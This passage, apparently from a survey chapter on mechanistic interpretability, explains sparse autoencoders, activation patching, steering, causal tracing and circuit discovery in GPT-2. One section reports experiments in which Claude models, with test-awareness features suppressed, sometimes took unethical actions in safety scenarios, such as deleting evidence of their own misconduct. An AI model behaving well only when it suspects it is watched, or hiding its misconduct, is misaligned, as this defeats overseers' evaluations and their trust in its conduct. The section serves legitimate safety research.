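| JumpReLU, with thresholds of 0.5, 1.0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 | Whatever exceeds that feature's own threshold | 2.0, 0, 0.3, 0, 0 |

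TopK limits the number of active features directly, so it needs no penalty on their strength and causes no shrinkage. Its drawback is that it allows the same number of features for a comma as for a dense line of code. BatchTopK instead limits the total across a batch of tokens, so the number can vary from token to token. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature during training. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU gives the most accurate reconstructions for a given number of active features but needs the most tuning. They also warn that more accurate reconstructions don't reliably make an SAE more useful for other purposes.

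### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of various sizes on 8 billion activations and mainly studied one with 4,096 features. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the one that matched the feature best responded to a mixture of languages other than English.

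To see whether this feature was typical, one of the authors scored 162 features and neurons for how easy they were to interpret, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 for neurons. The researchers also had Claude write descriptions from examples, then use them to judge which next tokens a feature or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. (Scores like these need care, because SAEs fitted to randomised networks sometimes get similar ones.)

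In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all its strongest activations were on mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones included mentions of other landmarks. It also responded to the bridge in other languages and in pictures, though the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying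 the toll if asked how to spend $10.

One feature that an SAE found in Claude responded to mistakes in code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it was also active on division by zero and other errors. When the researchers raised it on correct code, Claude invented an error message. When they set it far below zero on faulty code, Claude gave the output that the code would have produced without the fault. The researchers had based their description of the feature only on what activated it, so these effects were an independent test of that description.

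### What the reconstruction leaves out

The simplest way for an SAE to fail is to reconstruct activations poorly. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variation in its activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

A researcher can measure how much the missing part matters by feeding the rebuilt activations into the rest of the network. Suppose a model's loss is normally 3.0 and rises to 4.0 when the researcher sets a layer's activations to zero. If the loss is 3.21 with the rebuilt activations, the SAE has recovered 79% of the layer's contribution, which is the figure Bricken and colleagues reported for their 4,096 features. With 131,072 features, they recovered 94.5%. They advise against reading too much into such percentages, because they expect each further gain to take more and more features. An SAE can also score high while making the model noticeably worse, because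 the score compares it with deleting the whole layer, which can do much more damage.

Reconstruction error can spoil experiments too. Suppose a researcher doubles the strength of feature A in the example above and passes the decoder's output to the next layer. The activation changes from (1.8, 0.4) to (3.6, 0), so the 0.4 has disappeared as well, and any change in the model's behaviour might be due to that. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that keeps the error:

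h′ = h + W₂(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited list of strengths. In the example, h′ is (3.6, 0.4), and only feature A has changed.

Large SAEs also waste much of their capacity on dead features, which are almost never active. In the three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2%, 35% and 65% of the features were dead, so the largest, with 34 million features, had only about 12 million working ones. Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead features by periodically resetting their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly.

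### Features that split, and features that go quiet

Researchers choose how many features an SAE has, and that number affects which features they find. The smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco. The next had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting, and they can see it by training SAEs of several sizes and comparing the directions of their features.

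Splitting can be an improvement. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for the word "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Splitting can also produce a feature that responds to the word "bank" anywhere, which is less useful. In either case, the number of features an SAE has for a subject doesn't show how finely the model divides it. Bricken and colleagues suspected that there is an ideal set of features, grouped in tight clusters, and that a small SAE summarizes each cluster, which would make the size of the SAE less important than it seems.

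An SAE can lack features for concepts the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how often it appears in the training text. The researchers estimate that an SAE would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Safety researchers may most want to find features for the rarest concepts.

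Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" along two directions at right angles, and both have strength 1 when the token is "short". An SAE with a feature for each direction would need a total strength of 2 to rebuild this activation, while a single feature pointing halfway between them would need only 1.41. Training penalises total strength, so it favours a "short" feature that includes the first-letter information. The SAE still has a "starts with S" feature for other words, but that feature is inactive on "short".

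The "starts with S" feature misses some words that start with S, but someone who read only the texts that activate it would see no errors and conclude that it worked perfectly. To find the missed words, a researcher can train a probe for the same property and look for tokens where the probe responds strongly and the feature doesn't. If another feature active on those tokens points partly in the probe's direction, it has probably absorbed the property. Because features can miss cases in this way, an inactive feature for deception would be weak evidence that a model isn't deceiving anyone.

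### Two dictionaries for the same data

Training an SAE from different random weights can give a substantially different set of features. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half the features stay the same, although common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from different random weights, fitted a new SAE to it, and found a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original Arabic feature. For rarer features, a researcher needs to repeat the training before claiming that a feature belongs to the model and not just to one SAE. This variation also makes it hard to tell whether a new type of SAE is better than an old one or just had a favourable random start.

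Several dictionaries may fit the data equally well, so bad training isn't the only cause. For example, a model might have two activations per token, and the data might be the four pairs in the table below. One dictionary has four directions: east (1, 0), north (0, 1), west (−1, 0) and south (0, −1). The other has the same four directions turned anticlockwise by about 53°: east′ (0.6, 0.8), north′ (−0.8, 0.6), west′ (−0.6, −0.8) and south′ (0.8, −0.6).

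| Activation | Dictionary 1 | Dictionary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 east + 1 north | 2 east′ + 1 south′ |
| (−1, 2) | 2 north + 1 west | 2 north′ + 1 east′ |
| (−2, −1) | 2 west + 1 south | 2 west′ + 1 north′ |
| (1, −2) | 2 south + 1 east | 2 south′ + 1 west′ |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, using two features with a total strength of 3, so the training formula gives them identical scores. But a researcher who labelled features by their strongest examples could describe the two dictionaries quite differently. In dictionary 1, the first two activations share the feature north, which is strongest on the second activation, while in dictionary 2 they share east′, which is strongest on the first.

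More varied data can decide between dictionaries 1 and 2. If (1, 0) also appeared, dictionary 1 would need one feature with a strength of 1, while dictionary 2 would need two with a total strength of 1.4. But the sparsest dictionary doesn't necessarily contain the features the network uses. A third dictionary, with a direction pointing at each of the original four activations, needs only one feature for each, with a strength of 2.24. Training would select it over the other two even if the network had built these activations out of east, north, west and south.

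Mathematicians have proved that there is only one way to split activations into features under certain conditions, including that the features' directions are close enough to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think language models are unlikely to meet that condition. Some researchers have retrained the language model together with its SAE, forcing the directions to be perpendicular. This makes the features much easier to identify, but they are features of the modified model.

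Researchers can test whether SAEs find the right features by generating artificial data from a known dictionary of features. In one experiment with 128 true features, described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 features per input but only 23.4% when it kept 50. With a real model, nobody knows in advance how many features to keep. Good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are right either. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that TopK SAEs reconstructed sentence representations well, but that their features matched a list of known concepts less closely than those of SAEs trained with concept labels.

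### Comparisons with probes

If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe (a classifier trained on the model's activations) built from a few of them should work on new kinds of data, because it would rely on the concept itself and not on accidents of the training examples. The Google DeepMind team made and tested this prediction, and found that SAE probes mostly did not generalise better than ordinary ones. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). After these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

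Other researchers have reported better results, and the choice of baseline explains at least some of the difference. In one comparison on Google's Gemma models, classifiers (probes) that used SAE features beat those that used the raw activations at the last token. But reading only the last token can make for a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with a stronger baseline, an attention probe on the raw activations. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the SAE probes' apparent advantage shrank in this comparison, but they caution that the baseline can't explain the whole disagreement, because both studies tried combining information across tokens.

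The negative results aren't very surprising. An SAE computes its features from the activations and loses some information, so a probe on the features can beat a probe on the activations only if the SAE has put the remaining information in a more convenient form. With plenty of good labels, an ordinary probe can learn a suitable direction directly from the activations.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

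Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test the wrong thing, because SAEs are meant to suggest what to look for. The DeepMind team largely agrees. It credits SAEs with finding the features for familiar names described earlier, and with helping to extract a hidden goal from a model and to discover that models plan ahead.

Bricken and colleagues found three features in their one-layer model that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. One preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third seemed to follow no rule, but it turned out to respond to strings that decode into ordinary text, a property researchers would probably not have thought to train a probe for. The difference between the first two came from how text is split into tokens. Two neighbouring digits would have been merged into one token, so a single digit is unlikely to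 be followed by a token that is another digit.

Anthropic now uses SAEs to investigate worrying behaviour by models. Its researchers start from a conversation where the behaviour occurred and look through the active features for signs of, say, distress or a suspicion of being tested. They can then use a feature they find as a probe on other conversations. The comparisons between SAEs and probes don't measure how well the two work together in this way.

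The number of active features makes an SAE's output hard to study. If 100 features are active on each token, a 2,000-token reply produces 200,000 activations to look through, many of them related to grammar or particular words. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the residual stream over each whole turn of a conversation before training the SAE, which leaves one list of active features per turn. To test this, they asked the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and it wrongly answered 95. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

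Averaging blurs the details. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to identify which of ten turns a list of features described, it succeeded 95% of the time with features from the ordinary SAE and 74% with features from the averaged one. But when it judged which list described a turn more completely, it preferred the averaged features 77% of the time. Completeness is probably more valuable than detail for finding conversations that deserve a closer look.

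Other recent variants address the failures described above. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) also works with longer stretches of text, *Aligned Training* (2026) aims for more stable features, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) tries to make them more robust. Transcoders, a close relative, predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, so they are better suited to tracing a computation. Recent work suggests that most neurons already have one main job. If so, SAEs may be less necessary in the feed-forward blocks, but the residual stream has no neurons to study instead.

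Discovery with SAEs is also expensive. Google's Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, or about 6.3 × 10²² operations. A chip performing 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 175,000 hours. At $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, that would cost $210,000 to $350,000, not counting the cost of running the Gemma models or storing about 20 million gigabytes of activations. Other researchers can use the finished SAEs for free, which spreads the cost over many projects. But if the concept they need is missing, they may have to train a new SAE, which may also lack it.

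## Changing activations to test causes

An SAE feature, like a direction from a probe, may accompany a behaviour without helping to cause it. If a "Texas" feature is active whenever a model answers "Austin", some earlier part of the network might produce both, and observing the model on more prompts won't show whether the feature contributes to the answer.

A researcher with a copy of a network can test whether a feature affects its answer by running the same prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature changed. The weights are also the same in both runs, so if the answer differs, the change to the feature must be the reason. This comparison is exact, whereas medical researchers need large randomised trials to approximate it, but working out what the difference means is harder than making the comparison.

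### Three kinds of intervention

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by overwriting its output with zeros. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another run. Steering adds a vector to the activations or removes one, usually at every token while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction, such as an SAE feature or a difference of means, and α is the strength. A negative α suppresses whatever v represents.

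Ablating a "Texas" feature tests whether the model needs it to answer "Austin". Steering with the same feature on a prompt about Ohio tests whether it can shift the model's output towards Texas. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations. Ablating an attention head removes all the information it carries, which may include the fact that the prompt is about a capital city. Patching from a similar prompt changes only the information that differs between the two prompts.

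### Calculating a patching effect

Suppose a researcher wants to know where the model distinguishes Dallas from Oakland. The researcher scores the model's output as the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento".

1. The researcher runs the clean prompt, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and saves the activations. The score is 3.
2. They run a corrupted prompt, with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The score is −1.
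3. They run the Oakland prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the Dallas run. The score is now 2.

The normalised patching effect is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4

so this one activation restores 75% of the behaviour. The effects of different activations don't have to add up to 100%. If the same information passes through layer 10 and then layer 11, patching either layer could restore 75%.

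The prompts need the same number of tokens, or their positions won't match. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged prompts, therefore uses patching only for swapped words and spelling mistakes and excludes any pair whose token counts differ.

The choice of score can change the result. If the model were choosing between only these two cities, scores of −1, 2 and 3 would correspond to probabilities for "Austin" of 27%, 88% and 95%. The same patch restores about 90% when measured in probability. A researcher who recorded only which city ranked first would report 100%. The 2024 guide recommends including at least one score that is roughly linear in the logits, because most patching effects add up in logits and not in probabilities.

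### Restoring and corrupting

The example above restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. A researcher can also do the reverse and put the Oakland activation into the Dallas run. Restoring tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting tests whether it is necessary. The results can be completely different, as they would be in a network where two heads, A and B, carry the information:

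| Intervention | If the network needs both heads | If either head is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A only | No effect | Full effect |
| Corrupt A only | Full effect | No effect |

Corrupting one head at a time would miss both heads when either can stand in for the other, and restoring one at a time would miss both when they have to work together. Even if restoring A has the full effect, this shows only that A is enough given the rest of the prompt, which still mentions capitals and states.

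### Choosing a replacement value

Suppose a neuron's activation varies between 8 and 12 and averages 10. Replacing it with zero, called zero ablation, removes the variation but also removes a constant that later layers may rely on. If the model then fails, the neuron's information may have been important, or the later layers may have received an input unlike any in training. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that rate answers, therefore treats zero ablation as unnatural by design and suggests it for cases with no matching pair of texts.

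Replacing the activation with its mean, 10, removes only its variation. But a mean can also be a value the network doesn't normally produce. For example, the small network that learned modular addition placed numbers around circles, and the average of those points is the centre, which represents no number.

The third option is to resample, which means using the activation from another, randomly chosen input. The network does produce that value, although perhaps never together with the other activations in the current run. The result also depends on which input the researcher draws, so they need to average over many.

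Researchers can similarly choose whether to corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of some tokens or by swapping in different tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that this choice and the choice of score can both change which parts of a model appear to matter. It recommends swapping tokens, partly because of tentative evidence that some kinds of corruption make models behave abnormally.

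### When later layers compensate

Corruption and ablation can both understate a component's importance, because other parts of the network may compensate for the change. Google DeepMind's team encountered this effect, called self-repair. Suppose head A adds 2 to the score for "Austin". A later head, B, normally adds nothing, but adds 1.5 when A's contribution is missing. Ablating A then lowers the score by only 0.5, so A looks unimportant.

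Some compensation happens without a backup head, because transformers rescale the residual stream before using it. For example, suppose the network rescales a stream of (3, 4) to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8), and the score is the sum of the two entries, 1.4. If a researcher changes the 4 to 0, the network rescales (3, 0) to (1, 0), so the score falls to 1 rather than the 0.6 they might expect. The rescaling halves the damage, although no other component has changed what it adds.

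To detect compensation, a researcher can repeat the ablation while holding all later components and the rescaling at their original values. In the example with two heads, the score would then fall by 2 instead of 0.5. The larger figure measures what A contributed in the original run, and the smaller one measures the effect of removing A from the model. Both are correct, so researchers need to state which one they are reporting.

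### Where a model keeps a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a form of restoration called causal tracing to look for where a language model recalls facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". The researchers added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely, then restored one activation vector at a time to see which ones made "Seattle" likely again.

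Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at a single position, the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, but the large effect at the subject's name was a new finding. Most of that effect seemed to come from the feed-forward blocks. Restoring their output there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

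The researchers checked this by restoring early states while holding the feed-forward blocks at their corrupted values. The lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests they had been acting through those blocks. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

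To test the idea, they edited a feed-forward block's output matrix, W₂, so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. Let k be the neuron activations for "Space Needle" and v an output vector that leads to "Paris". A simplified version of the edit is

W₂′ = W₂ + (v − W₂k)kᵀ / (k · k)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v, while any input at right angles to k gives the same output as before. The full method, ROME, also accounts for how neuron activations usually vary, so that the edit disturbs other facts less. In one test of 10,000 facts, edited models gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time.

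This seemed to be good confirmation that the middle layers store facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested it in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by comparing tracing and editing one fact at a time. For each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they calculated the normalised effect at each layer and then tried editing the fact at various layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where the effect is largest.

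Stronger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. Knowing only which layer the researchers had edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers well outside the range that ROME and a related method edit successfully.

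Those percentages call for caution because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation, so ROME's high success rate can't fully explain the low percentages.

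Many layers may store the same fact, and an edit in one layer may override what the others contribute. A successful edit therefore may not show where the model originally stored the fact.

### What "the fact is stored here" can mean

When people say a fact "is stored" somewhere in a model, they may mean that the activations there carry the fact while the model runs, that the weights there produce it, or that changing those weights is the best way to change the model's answer.

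Causal tracing directly supports only the first meaning. Holding the feed-forward blocks at their corrupted values gives some support to the second, as an average over many facts. Hase and colleagues showed that the third doesn't follow from the other two.

These results also weaken the case for confirming a location by editing it and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected. A successful edit is poor evidence for a location if edits elsewhere would have worked equally well, so researchers need to try other locations too. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with helping to show that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. But the experiments covered only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. A more accurate claim for GPT-2 XL would be that restoring layer 15 at the subject's last token recovers nearly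 half of the probability lost to noise.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

A model may behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes using steering to investigate this. Researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It never acted unethically, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it mentioned that it might be in a test.

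The researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent this suspicion. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two contrasting texts, such as one describing the assistant as being tested and one describing it as talking with a user. They then suppressed one vector at a time at every token.

Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. For most vectors, the rate of misaligned actions (the unethical actions that the scenarios invited) stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rates were 8–9%. Suppressing ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen features caused no misaligned actions, which is evidence that the effect depended on the direction suppressed. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about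 11% of the scenarios without steering.

Google DeepMind says the experiment revealed that Sonnet 4.5 showed misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%. The system card supports the figure but not such a strong reading. The 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, each based on 100 prompts, and the researchers had tuned the strength of the steering to produce visible effects. The rate rose from zero to only a few percent in a second test, which gave the model chances to sabotage research, and stayed at zero in a third, on financial crimes.

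Steering may also have changed more than the model's suspicion. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the written reasoning that usually comes before such actions. Anthropic thinks the steering may simply have made the model's reasoning worse. A vector might also combine awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, but Anthropic thinks this is less likely because the contrasting texts don't mention good or bad conduct. The random features are a weaker control for the vectors from those texts because the researchers matched their size only to that of the other SAE features.

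The experiment is good evidence that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on representations related to being tested. It does not show how often the model would misbehave in real use, where nobody is suppressing its activations. The same experiment on a version of the model from partway through training produced more misaligned actions, in some cases more than Sonnet 4 took. Anthropic concludes that later training probably improved the model's behaviour in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests.

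The problem persists. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### AxBench and its critics

A vector that changes behaviour in one experiment may still be a poor way to control a model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features for two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In the steering test, each method had to make a model work a concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, and a zero on any rating made the overall score zero.

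| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

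Asking the model to mention the concept steered it far better than any SAE feature did, and so did fine-tuning. Even a difference of means beat the SAEs. The linear probe was among the best detectors but among the worst at steering. The direction that best separates two groups isn't always the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose a concept adds (1, 1) to the activations, but the second number also varies a lot for unrelated reasons. A good probe would rely mainly on the first number, so steering with its direction would barely change the second and would supply little more than half of what the concept normally adds.

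Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs scored low partly because of their labels. Software had written the labels from the texts that activated each feature, and they often described individual words rather than broader ideas. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue against relying on such texts, because some features mainly respond to a pattern in the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both. One feature was active on the word "primary", but at high strength it only made the model repeat "school". Another made the model write fluently about hair, although the texts that activated it did not match the words it promoted.

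Arad and colleagues find the second kind by amplifying a feature on a neutral prompt and checking whether the words its direction points to become more likely. In their setup, keeping only the features that passed this test raised the SAE score for layer 20 of the larger Gemma model from 0.293 to 0.546. AxBench had reported 0.191, so the filter accounts for only part of the improvement over that figure. Prompting scored 1.075 on the same model.

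In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching them to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. Their SAEs steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but usually less well than prompting.

Wu and colleagues write that they chose the best strength for each concept in AxBench. This contradicts Jørgensen and Hansen's statement that AxBench used one strength for all features, which would have helped explain the difference in results. Jørgensen and Hansen searched more thoroughly, with 20 strengths and 20 instructions per feature, compared with 14 and 10 in AxBench. The more important difference is that AxBench began with a list of concepts and required every method to handle all of them, while Jørgensen and Hansen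 began with the features and kept the ones that matched a tag well. Prompting also scored higher with their simpler labels, so some of the SAEs' improvement probably came from easier concepts.

The two results are therefore compatible: some SAE features steer well, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't count on finding a feature that does so. The method also didn't transfer to every model. Jørgensen and Hansen failed to get good steering from a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

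### Side effects of steering

Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and give examples of how it distorts a model's answers. With an "alcohol" feature raised, the model correctly gave "Bonsoir" as the French for "good evening", but added a warning about drinking too much. With a "China" feature raised, it answered a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. Wu and colleagues found that, with every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. In the later layers it usually also made the concept more prominent, so researchers have to balance the two effects.

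Researchers can look for this damage by measuring abilities that the steering shouldn't affect, and by steering with random vectors of the same size. They still have to find a suitable feature and strength, and the usual statistical shortcuts are unreliable. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activity best tracks a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it. A concept may be split across several similar features, so the paper suggests including those that lie close to a probe's direction.

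Before running the model, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, predicted which features would be hard to steer from how closely other features' directions crowd around each feature's own. Their predictions had AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.82. On Qwen3-8B, the method helped predict whether a feature could steer the model, but not how much steering strength a workable feature would need.

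## Tracing a computation from input to output

A steering experiment can show that a "Texas" feature affects the answer, but it doesn't show what activates the feature or what responds to it. To trace the whole sequence, researchers combine many findings into a circuit. They usually work backwards from the output, finding the components that act on it directly, then the components that act on those, until they reach the words of the prompt.

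### How GPT-2 chooses between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, chooses the name to follow "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers measured the logit of the correct name (here "Mary") minus the logit of the wrong one ("John"). This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

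Ordinary patching can show that a head matters, but not whether it acts on the output directly or through another head. The researchers therefore used path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another:

1. They ran the original sentence and a version with three unrelated names, and saved the activations from both.
2. They ran the original again with every head held at its original output, except the head under test, which got its output from the other version. The feed-forward blocks recalculated as usual.
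3. They recorded what the receiving component computed in this run.
4. They ran the original once more, gave the receiving component the recorded value, and let everything after it recalculate.

A large fall in the score meant the path was important. When the researchers took the final residual stream as the receiver, the score fell most for three heads in the last layers. These "name movers" put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" and copied the name they attended to. To check the copying, the researchers passed names through the heads' output weights. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

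Next, they took the name movers' queries as the receiver, to find out why those heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". This led to four heads that attend from the last word to the second "John". Tracing back from those four led to heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
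| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that mark to detect the repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
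| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

The S-inhibition heads passed on the position of the repeated name more than the name itself. The researchers tested this by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The score fell only from 3.55 to 2.45 when the altered sentences had a random name but the right position. It fell to −0.99 when they had the right name but the wrong position, which means the model now rated "John" as more likely than the correct name.

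### How much the circuit accounts for

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences containing three unrelated names. The remaining 26 heads scored 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, giving the circuit a faithfulness of 87%.

A circuit can have a high faithfulness score and still be incomplete. A reduced version with only 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the full 26-head circuit did. But disabling the three name movers in the full model lowered its score by only 5%, because the backups took over. The reduced circuit has no backups, so it can't reproduce this behavior.

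The researchers turned this into a test of completeness by removing the same heads from the 26-head circuit and from the full model, then comparing the two scores. The scores were close when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the sets that would cause the largest mismatch, they found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original score. The circuit was still missing something important, and the sets they found were hard to interpret.

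The researchers also predicted from the circuit that repeating "Mary" as well would confuse the model, because it appears to rely on detecting a repeated name. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model prefer "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead had no such effect.

This supports the role of repetition, but it also conflicts with the simple algorithm that the circuit supposedly carries out: list the names, remove any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. When both names are repeated, the algorithm leaves no name to output, yet the model still chose correctly 77% of the time. Later experiments found that GPT-2 largely reuses the same heads on such sentences, with some extra connections, so the list of heads generalised better than the description of what they do.

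*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small is only 79.7% accurate on this task, presumably because the paper counts an answer as correct only when "Mary" is the model's top prediction. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever "Mary" beat "John", even if another word beat both, so their circuit explains a choice between two names and not the whole prediction. Joseph Miller and others showed in 2024 that faithfulness scores also depend heavily on how researchers disable the rest of the network. The circuit's omission of the feed-forward blocks matters too, because GPT-2 failed completely when researchers disabled them all, although it could do without any one of them after the first.

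### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues chose each step of their search by hand. In 2023 one of them, Arthur Conmy, and other researchers automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every connection in the network and works back from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt and measures how much the output probabilities change. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection permanently. On a task about comparing years, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections.

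ACDC is slow because it has to run the model again for each connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using gradients:

estimated effect = (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient of the score

This takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients. The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly between the two values, but can be badly wrong otherwise.

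For example, suppose the score is ReLU(a − 1), and a component's value a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Actually patching the component lowers the score from 2 to 0, an effect of −2. The gradient at the clean value is 1, and multiplying it by the change in a, −3, gives an estimate of −3. The gradient at the corrupted value is 0, so an estimate made there would miss the component. Averaging the gradients at several points between the two values is more accurate. At 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 the gradients are 0, 1 and 1, which average to two thirds and give the correct effect, −2. Each extra point requires more computation, but far less than testing tens of thousands of connections separately.

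Aaquib Syed and others found that even the simple gradient method, which is faster than ACDC, recovered known circuits better. A sensible compromise is to use gradients to shortlist connections and then test those by patching. Each approach produces a list of connections, and a person still has to work out what each one does.

### Building an attribution graph

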